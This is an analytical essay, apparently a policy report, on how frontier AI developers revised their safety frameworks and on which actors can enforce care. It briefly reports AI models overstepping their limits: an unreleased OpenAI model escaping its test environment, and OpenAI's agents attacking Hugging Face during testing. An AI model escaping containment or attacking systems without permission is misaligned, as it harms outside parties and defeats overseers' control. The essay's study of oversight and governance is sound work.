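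xAI was late with its framework as well as its report. It published a draft in February 2025 and set itself a deadline for the final version, which it then missed, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported in May. The final version appeared in August and was weaker. In the draft, xAI had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, Stelling and colleagues found, it said only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted documents, and it had changed "would" to "may" in several other places.

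### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A company that finds a promise inconvenient can also rewrite it. OpenAI did so in April 2025 with the clause that lets it adjust its requirements when a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first establish that the risks have really changed. It must also:

- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
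- announce the adjustment publicly;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI's reasoning is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, strict safeguards at OpenAI may drive customers to a careless competitor without protecting anyone. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy also allowed weaker safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework let the company compare a model's added risk with that of rivals' models.

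Critics argue that companies can escape their commitments just when those commitments would start to matter. The AI Downside's article *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) objects that companies can revise their own rules at will. Stelling and colleagues argue that if each company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards lowers them for everyone.

OpenAI's last condition limits this problem but does not remove it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 50%. If OpenAI judged that the overall risk had hardly risen, it could in principle drop to 51%, but not to 49%, which would make its safeguards weaker than the rival's. If every developer had the same clause, the least careful one could bring the whole industry down nearly to its own level.

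### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was stricter. If a model became too dangerous for the existing safeguards, Anthropic would pause until they caught up, whatever its rivals did. The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stronger protections than any earlier model. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

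In February 2026 Anthropic removed the unilateral promise to pause. It gave several reasons:

- If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.
- Some of the safeguards that future models would need, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve without government help.
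- Tests had proved too imprecise to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold.
- Governments had not followed with the rules Anthropic had hoped for.

The new version still provided for a delay, but only if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change. Its review panel described a "moving goalpost" across the industry, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios noted that the panel includes several prominent advocates of much stricter limits on AI. Chris Painter of METR, who was more sympathetic, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm.

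The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allow companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the weaker language in xAI's and Google DeepMind's new versions, whereas Anthropic explained its changes at length. Anthropic's explanation satisfies the requirement to give reasons, but it is much harder to reconcile with the commitment "not to develop or deploy" a model with intolerable risks, which had no exception for what rivals were doing.

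### Is a conditional promise weaker or more honest?

A promise that a company would not keep can do harm, because a legislature may put off writing a law in the belief that the company will stop by itself. If Anthropic's leaders had concluded by February 2026 that they would not pause alone, it was better to say so. But people make promises partly to bind themselves when they would later rather not comply, and a company that revises its promise as that time approaches gets little of this benefit.

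Whether a company is more likely to pause under a conditional promise than an unconditional one depends partly on how likely its rivals are to pause. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a company would keep an unconditional promise to pause. The company replaces it with a promise to pause only if its main rivals do, which outsiders are 80% sure it would keep. If the rivals have a 40% chance of pausing, the chance that the company pauses is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, about the same as before. If the rivals have only a 10% chance of pausing, the company's chance falls to 8%.

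The coordinated pause that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed in 2026 would require competitors in several countries to stop together. Because such conditions are hard to meet, the new promises are probably much weaker than the old ones, even if they are more honest.

The effect of a conditional promise also depends on how the companies start. If two companies each promise to be careful unless the other is careless, and both start out careful, both will stay careful. But if each promises to pause once the other has paused, both can keep their word forever without pausing. OpenAI's clause about rivals is the first kind of promise, since its safeguards stay in place until a rival releases something dangerous. The 2026 endorsements of a coordinated pause are closer to the second kind, because no company offered to go first.

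### When OpenAI did stop

A framework with an escape clause can still constrain a company. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company halted work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it.

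Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model improves through trial and error, on the newest models it planned to release. The pause was still in force for its largest model, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026). The report sceptically described such announcements as the latest fashion among American AI companies for showing off what their models can do.

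The pause set OpenAI back too much to be only advertising, but we can't attribute it entirely to the framework. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) linked the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI might have paused after such an incident even if it had never published a framework.

### Normalization of deviance

So far the companies have known they were changing their promises. An organization can also lower its standards without noticing. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

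Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings, but from 1981 onwards they found damage after some flights. Vaughan describes a sequence that repeated itself:

1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
2. They formally record that the risk is greater than they had thought.
3. They analyse the evidence and find a reason to think that the joint will still hold.
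4. Managers and engineers officially accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, so the damage now counts as normal.

On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the O-rings from sealing. Earlier, others had had to prove that a launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. According to Vaughan, the people involved followed the rules and sincerely believed that the shuttle was fit to fly.

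The last step is mistaken because the shuttle had flown only 24 times before the disaster. If every flight had a 4% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Such a record is good evidence against very large risks but weak evidence against a risk of one in 25, which would be intolerable for a passenger aircraft.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift. They identify four causes and illustrate them with Challenger, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft:

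| Cause | Older example | Claimed equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | NASA's launch schedule had slipped repeatedly | Developers race to release models |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Earlier models caused no catastrophe |
| Information that doesn't reach decision-makers | Operators at Three Mile Island handled faults informally, without reporting them | Safety teams' concerns may not affect releases |
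| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Developers write and apply their own frameworks |

### Does the theory fit AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues admit they have no proof of drift. We would expect researchers to resign in protest and companies to revise their policies if standards were slipping, but also if organizations were learning under difficult conditions. The three cases all ended in disaster, so they show how drift can happen, but not how often organizations under similar pressure avoid it.

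The paper does propose a test. If companies are learning, they should revise their policies in response to new information about safety. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, and the rules should become more permissive. The main revisions described so far give a rough first result:

| Revision | Direction | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: clause about rivals | Looser | What rivals might do |
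| xAI, August 2025: "would" becomes "may" | Looser | None given |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: manipulation added, other thresholds vaguer | Mixed | Research on manipulation; none clear for the looser parts |
| Anthropic, February 2026: promise to pause removed | Looser | Rivals, politics and technical limits |
| OpenAI, August 2026: more monitoring and isolation | Stricter | A hacking incident and test results |

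Competition appears mostly in cases where companies loosened their rules, and safety information in cases where they tightened them. This gives the theory some support, but five well-known cases are not a fair sample. A rival's launch shortly before a revision would not show that competition caused it, because rivals launch models so often. If developers together release 25 notable models a year at random times, there is an 87% chance that at least one comes out in the 30 days before any given revision. A better study would include every revision and have people who don't know the dates judge whether each one loosened or tightened the rules.

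The theory also fits the most prominent case poorly. Vaughan's engineers did not realize that their standards had slipped, whereas Anthropic announced that it was dropping a promise and explained why, which looks more like a deliberate response to competition. The theory fits better with what happens inside a company when a model misbehaves in a test, nothing terrible follows, and staff worry a little less the next time. Very little of this would show up in public policy documents, but The New York Times's report that OpenAI executives dismissed warnings before the hacking incidents is closer to that pattern.

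### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Comparing companies that joined a self-regulation scheme with companies that did not helps show whether such schemes work. The chemical industry is a good case. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the industry's main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management practices that all its members had to adopt. For many years the programme did not require outside verification, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

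Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. American law required the plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the researchers did not have to rely on the programme's own claims. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release. They could then compare a company's plants with what was expected, and check whether the plants improved faster after the company joined the programme.

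Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses more slowly. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than others in their industry, which suggests that some joined more for the programme's good reputation than for its discipline.

Without the comparison with non-members, Responsible Care could have looked like a success. Pollution was falling across the industry, so members could truthfully report that theirs had fallen too. Similarly, some AI companies that list their safety improvements since Seoul would have made them without signing anything.

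Later research is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that from 1988 to 2001, members' plants released about 16% more toxic air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that companies were better at keeping promises that also protected themselves, since an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

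### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

American nuclear power had a more demanding scheme. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and confusing instruments misled the operators. Within nine months the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. According to Joseph Rees's study *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), they did so because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

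INPO's system had several layers:

1. *Peer inspection.* Every couple of years, a team that included staff from other companies spent about two weeks at each plant, watching people work.
2. *Grades.* INPO rated each plant from 1 to 5 and discussed the ratings at a private meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant faced the people whose opinion mattered most.
3. *Insurance.* The industry's own insurer required INPO membership and charged less for well-rated plants.
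4. *A regulator.* The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could fine a company or close its plant.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator's power to shut plants down mattered. INPO, the industry's own safety organization, had criticized the plant's management for years, with little effect while the plant was still earning money. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left.

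The industry's record improved greatly. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO's contribution is uncertain, because the regulator also became stricter after 1979 and every operator joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. The system also failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the commission had noticed the damage in time.

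INPO also kept its ratings secret. Managers could admit problems to their peers without alarming the public, but residents near a badly run plant could not find out how it had scored.

### When does self-regulation hold?

A simple inequality captures much of the difference between the two industries. Let *c* be what it costs a company to keep a promise, *b* what the company itself gains by keeping it, *q* the chance that someone with power over the company discovers a breach, and *L* what it would then lose. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

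*c* − *b* ≤ *q* × *L*.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $50 million and saves it $10 million in accidents. If a breach has a 20% chance of discovery, the company complies only if discovery would cost it at least $200 million. If regular inspections raise the chance to 80%, a loss of $50 million is enough. Inspection and punishment can partly replace each other, but if either is zero, the company's only reason to comply is its own interest in the measure. INPO had both inspection and punishment. Responsible Care had close to none of either, which fits the finding that its members cut accidents but not pollution.

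The inequality treats one company at a time. INPO had three further advantages as a group: every operator belonged, they all expected to suffer for one another's accidents, and they could share what they learned at little cost because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. Frontier developers meet these conditions only in part:

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
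|---|---|---|---|
| Someone inspects the members | No outside check | Peer teams, every couple of years | Evaluators at Anthropic; other signatories have yet to appoint auditors |
| A breach is expensive | No expulsions | Insurance, pressure from peers, possible closure | Mostly criticism |
| Everyone who matters belongs | No | Yes | No Chinese developer has signed the White House accord |
| One failure hurts everyone | Partly | Yes | Partly |
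| Members can help one another cheaply | Partly | Yes | Rarely, because they compete |

The strength of AI companies' shared interest in avoiding accidents is hard to judge. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, all the leading American developers came under pressure from Washington, much as nuclear operators had in 1979. But a serious failure at one AI company could send its customers to a rival, which could not happen to a utility with a local monopoly.

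Developers have started to discuss something closer to INPO. In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis had proposed the idea in July and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public must belong to that authority, it can fine them or ban them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. An AI body that tested models without these powers would resemble Responsible Care with better inspections. It could discover that a company had broken its promise, but the company would lose little more than it does today.

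## Who inside and around the companies must adopt the norms?

Six companies signed the White House accord, but people have to keep it. A manager has to approve the extra month of testing, and investors have to go on paying for computers that earn less in the meantime. To work out whose conduct matters most, we can ask two questions about each group:

- If it ignored the norm, could it undo the care that everyone else takes?
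- If it insisted on the norm, could it force the others to take care?

The norm can't last unless every group that can undo the others' precautions adopts it. A group that can only force others to be careful still matters, but another group with similar power could take its place.

Who must adopt the norms depends partly on how a company is organized. Suppose 2,000 employees can reach a secret that a foreign government wants, and each has a 99.9% chance of handling it properly for a year. The chance that all of them do so is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, and a single lapse can expose the secret. If the company lets only 50 equally careful people reach the secret, the chance rises to 95%.

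One careful person with the power to block a dangerous release may be enough to prevent it. Suppose the executives, the safety team and the board would each independently notice a serious flaw in a model half the time. If any of them can block the release, the flawed model is released only when all three miss the flaw, which happens 12.5% of the time. If the executives can overrule the others and trust only their own judgement, it is released half the time.

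### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols. The New York Times, which saw the messages, published the story on 29 September 2026, and Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) carries part of it.

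杨 (2026) adds, in a Chinese summary of the same story titled *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, that OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who signed the White House accord, and chief information security officer Dane Stuckey make many of the daily security decisions. Employees said Sam Altman was not closely involved. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but knows it has to improve faster.

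Five people gave Reuters similar accounts of OpenAI's defences against spies and thieves, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Staff began raising concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and took them to top leaders and the board. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says the repository does not contain its model weights and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. In October 2026, federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. One source said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

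We should allow for hindsight, because a large company receives many warnings and reporters look for the ones that came true. If staff send 100 warnings a year and only two precede a serious incident, an executive who dismisses any one of them will usually turn out to be right. But the two employees were worried about monitoring during tests, and the models escaped during a test. The executives also reportedly answered by talking about the schedule and gave no reason to think the monitoring was good enough.

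Executives can undo other people's careful work. The two employees found a weakness and reported it to the people in charge, but could not add the monitoring themselves.

### Can the safety team say no?

At most developers, including OpenAI, the safety team advises but does not make the final decision. Under the accord, companies should "empower" an internal team to check their controls, but the text does not mention any power to stop a release.

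Barkett and colleagues think this repeats an old mistake. NASA's safety engineers reported to the same managers who were under pressure to launch. In all three disasters the paper examines, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed proper processes when they overruled them. The paper recommends that safety staff report to someone outside the chain of command responsible for release dates, and have authority to delay or halt a release without being overridden by managers in that chain. It also recommends that a company record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it upwards without going through those managers.

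A written answer would have taken little effort in OpenAI's case. Somebody would have had to explain why the existing monitoring was adequate, and the board could have read the explanation. A veto causes more problems. A team that is blamed for every bad release but gets no credit for good ones will tend to block too much, and executives who dislike its decisions can appoint a more compliant head. A company could instead let the team halt a release for 30 days, after which the board would have to decide.

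### Staff who leave or speak out

A single researcher who resigns rarely changes a company's plans, but a large group that threatens to resign can. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Five days later Altman had returned, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

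Staff can therefore force a frontier developer to reverse a decision. But OpenAI's staff used that power to bring back a chief executive, and many expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. It is unclear whether they would also threaten to leave over a rushed safety test. The employees who signed July's letter on pacing made no such threat.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, refused. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

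California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting dangers, or to sign contracts with them that prevent it. The protection has four main limits:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
- They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that a catastrophic risk from its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.
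- They may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate.
- They get no protection under the act for going to a newspaper.

SB 53 would not have protected the two OpenAI employees if they had lost their jobs for talking to The New York Times, though other laws might have. It also may not protect an engineer who notices a problem outside their own job.

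The act also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This could prevent a repeat of what happened at OpenAI, since an email to an executive might not reach the board. But it works only if worried employees use the formal channel instead of messaging their boss.

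### Who controls the board?

A board can dismiss the chief executive, so in theory it can force everyone below it to be careful. But in 2023, OpenAI's directors found that they could not use that power against the wishes of the staff and Microsoft, the company's largest investor and main supplier of computing.

Anthropic tried to build a board that could resist such pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and holds a special share that carries votes but no profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, says that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains why that authority is weaker than it sounds:

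| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone |
| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders hold 50.1% of the votes |
| 1 | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must agree |

The trust can replace three of the seven directors by itself, one short of a majority. The legal scholar Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trust cannot make the company's everyday decisions, and that if it disagrees with the directors it has to go to the trouble of removing them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

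For now, Anthropic's caution depends mainly on its founders. That may suit people who have confidence in Dario Amodei, but it means the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do little if he changed his mind about caution.

### What shareholders learn and what they can do

Anthropic warned investors at length about risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on risk in the company's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

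Mowshowitz finds the length misleading because the prospectus mentions extinction only briefly and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. It also tells investors that the company will accept embedded evaluators but that the rest of "pacing" has to be industry-wide. It adds that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. A month after filing the prospectus, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run, which could reasonably have surprised shareholders.

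Even after a listing, Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so public shareholders would lose even if they all voted together. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue over that balance, so someone who is injured in an AI accident but owns no shares cannot bring such a case. In a listed company, owning $2 million of stock is enough to sue, which is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83.

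Gadinis expects investors' questions to reveal much more about the company than securities laws require it to disclose. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look for serious safety incidents and to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases or limit revenue. Shareholders can therefore use the same disclosure to press the company for either more or less care.

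The share price may create pressure for less care. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that some investors would discount Anthropic's stock because of the company's duty to the public. Yet Anthropic could easily afford some delay. Mowshowitz gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $800 million. That is under 1% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). A delay of a year, or one that permanently sent customers to a rival, would be much harder to absorb.

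Basu reports that Altman put off OpenAI's own listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions". That suggests he, too, expects public shareholders to make caution harder. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who also want growth. Investors have the most influence just before they invest, because afterwards most of those worried about safety can only sell their shares to someone less worried.

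### Chips and computing power

Suppliers have more leverage, because no company can train a frontier model without huge numbers of chips. Nvidia, which sells to most leading developers, could refuse to supply any company that lacks an independent auditor, and so impose the same condition on several rivals at once. None of them would fall behind the others by complying, so they would have much less reason to rush. But a supplier that sells to anyone who pays can undo everyone else's care by equipping a newcomer that ignores the norm.

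Anthropic's strategic partners have little financial reason to insist on these norms. Zinner reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion. According to the prospectus, the partners mostly hold non-voting shares, so any influence they have must come through their contracts.

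Those contracts already encourage speed. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the prospectus, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A company with such bills needs fast-growing sales for years. Mowshowitz says Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, but The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects it to burn billions in its first years as a listed company. A lease that let a developer postpone payments during a safety pause would make pausing cheaper for the developer and shift some of the cost to the supplier.

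Suppliers of computing power would be poorly placed to enforce safety norms because they may compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and develops rival models. If Google refused to provide computing power for a model it considered unsafe, outsiders couldn't be sure whether it was protecting the public or its own products.

### Why insurance covers only small disasters

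Insurers helped discipline nuclear operators by charging well-run plants less. AI companies have faced little of this pressure so far. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies, partly because one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

Even a willing insurer would care mainly about the losses it had to pay. Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%, saving society an average of $1 billion a year. If the developer's policy pays out at most $300 million, the safeguard saves the insurer only $3 million a year, so the insurer has no reason to cut the premium by more than that. Such a discount would barely affect a developer's decision about whether to spend $50 million on the safeguard. Insurance can therefore reward care against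 ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a client's files, but it gives developers little incentive to prevent catastrophes.

### Businesses that use the models

A business that deploys a model decides what the model can access. If a bank lets an AI agent move money without approval, a small fault in the agent can cause a large loss, however carefully the developer tested the agent. No single careless business can undo the whole industry's precautions, but many together could do a lot of harm.

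Business customers often push developers to interrupt them less. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compares two September launches. OpenAI warned customers to expect interruptions, while Anthropic, which was about to publish its prospectus, advertised that its new models would intervene 85% less often on medical and biological questions.

A filter that blocks fewer requests may be more accurate or just less sensitive. Suppose a filter used to block 10,000 requests, of which 90 were dangerous, and now blocks 1,500. It might still catch all 90, in which case customers are happier and nobody is less safe. But if Anthropic had made the filter less sensitive, so that it blocked dangerous and harmless requests less often in the same proportion, it would catch about 14. A business that wanted to reward care would ask what share of dangerous requests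 the filter stops, as well as how many requests it blocks.

### The defence department and Anthropic

Governments also buy AI, and a large buyer can make suppliers more careful by refusing to buy from careless ones. In 2026 the US defence department instead punished a developer for keeping limits on how the military could use its model.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked for the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic went to court. OpenAI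 quickly reached its own agreement with the department, which it said preserved similar limits. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, and Hegseth boasted that it had thrown the company out "forever".

There is a serious argument for the department's position. Unlike military officers, who answer to elected leaders and the law, a software company answers to neither voters nor soldiers. If Anthropic can decide which lawful operations its product supports, a private firm has gained a say in how the country defends itself, and commanders can't be sure the software will work in an emergency. The department also said it would no longer depend on one AI provider, which is sensible whatever one thinks of the dispute.

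Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law dates from before AI could combine scattered data into a profile of almost anyone. Requiring only that uses be lawful is a weak safeguard if the law has not caught up. A company is also normally free to turn down work it thinks is dangerous.

Both sides could have had most of what they wanted if the department had bought from someone else. The label went further, because it might have forced other defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work. The lost contract was worth little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Losing contractors and other agencies as customers would cost far more, and Nolan notes that the prospectus lists the Pentagon among the company's risks. Other developers will have noticed that refusing the department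 can put much more than one contract at risk.

The dispute was about how a customer uses a finished model, so it doesn't show whether the department opposes security or testing before release. It probably wants both, since a model that hacks other systems without permission would be a problem on a military network. The department could require a published safety report and an independent audit from every company that sells to it. That would reward careful developers without giving any of them control over military policy.

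### Evaluators need norms of their own

The accord lets each company choose its own outside evaluator. If nine evaluators are strict and one is lenient, a company that fears bad results can hire the lenient one. A single lenient evaluator can therefore undermine outside checks, so evaluators also need rules for their own conduct.

The most important norm for outside evaluators concerns money. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Accenture, Anthropic's other partner in embedded evaluation, also has a business helping clients adopt Claude, so a harsh report could hurt its own sales.

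There is good evidence that who pays an auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal standard, and the factories then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much the central fund achieved alone. AI developers could set up a similar fund, but judging whether a model might deceive its developer is much harder than measuring pollution.

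Barkett and colleagues also want evaluators to have funding and access that do not depend on the developer's goodwill. Access is harder to secure. People learn to assess frontier models mostly by building them, so the best-qualified evaluators tend to be a developer's current or former employees, and Barkett and colleagues expect the gap in expertise between companies and outsiders to widen each year. A waiting period before moving between evaluator and developer jobs would ease Karpf's worry about evaluators who hope to work for the company, but it would also make evaluator jobs, which are scarce, less attractive.

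There are also too few evaluators. METR's six-member team at Anthropic amounts to one evaluator for nearly 900 employees. The team can examine a few important questions closely, but it can't watch everything. The accord's other signatories will soon look for auditors among the same few specialists.

Evaluators also need a rule about what they publish. Barkett and colleagues point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes independently of airlines and regulators and publishes its findings in full. Publishing an AI evaluation in full would be risky if it explained how to build a stronger model or break into a computer system. Evaluators could still refuse any job that lets the company change their conclusions, and always state what kind of evidence the company removed. If every evaluator insisted on these terms, no developer could avoid them by hiring a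 different one.

### Who can undo care, and who can force it?

| Group | What it controls | Main incentive | If it does not adopt the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Schedules, budgets, releases | Staying ahead of rivals | They can undo everyone else's care |
| Safety teams | Tests and advice, rarely a veto | Preventing harm, keeping influence | Executives decide without reliable warnings |
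| Other technical staff | Their labour, and access to secrets | Pay, shares, belief in the work | One can leak a secret; together they can overrule a board |
| Boards | The chief executive's job | Duty to the company and, in some, to the public | Nobody inside can overrule the executives |
| Investors | New money and the share price | Returns | Caution becomes more expensive, but founders can still choose it |
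| Chip and cloud suppliers | Computing power | Sales, and the value of their stakes | Careless newcomers can buy what they need |
| Insurers | Premiums and exclusions | Avoiding large claims | Little changes for catastrophes |
| Businesses that use models | What a model can reach | Reliable work with few interruptions | Accidents increase, and developers loosen filters to win sales |
| Government as a customer | Large contracts and official approval | Capable tools with few restrictions | Developers learn that limits lose business |
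| Outside evaluators | What outsiders can believe | Independence, but also fees and future jobs | A careless company can buy a good report |

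## Must rival states and makers of open-weight models adopt them too?

An American company whose staff, board and suppliers all insist on care still has to compete with developers in China, and anyone can download some of those developers' best models. Many people in the American technology industry conclude that being careful is too risky for the country. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement at the start of President Trump's second term that said "America Must Win the AI War". It also quotes Marc Andreessen, who considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

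The argument for requiring rivals to adopt the norms too is that American precautions alone would change who builds dangerous AI without preventing anyone from building it. If American companies slowed down to take precautions and Chinese companies didn't, China would soon have the best models, and its government could use them for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. The world would be no safer from accidents either, because the least careful developer would lead. If that developer also published its weights, criminals could remove the model's refusals and run it where nobody could monitor them.

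This argument assumes that the followers are close enough to overtake the leaders, that they would ignore the norms, and that a Chinese lead would be worse for safety than hasty American development.

### How far behind are the followers?

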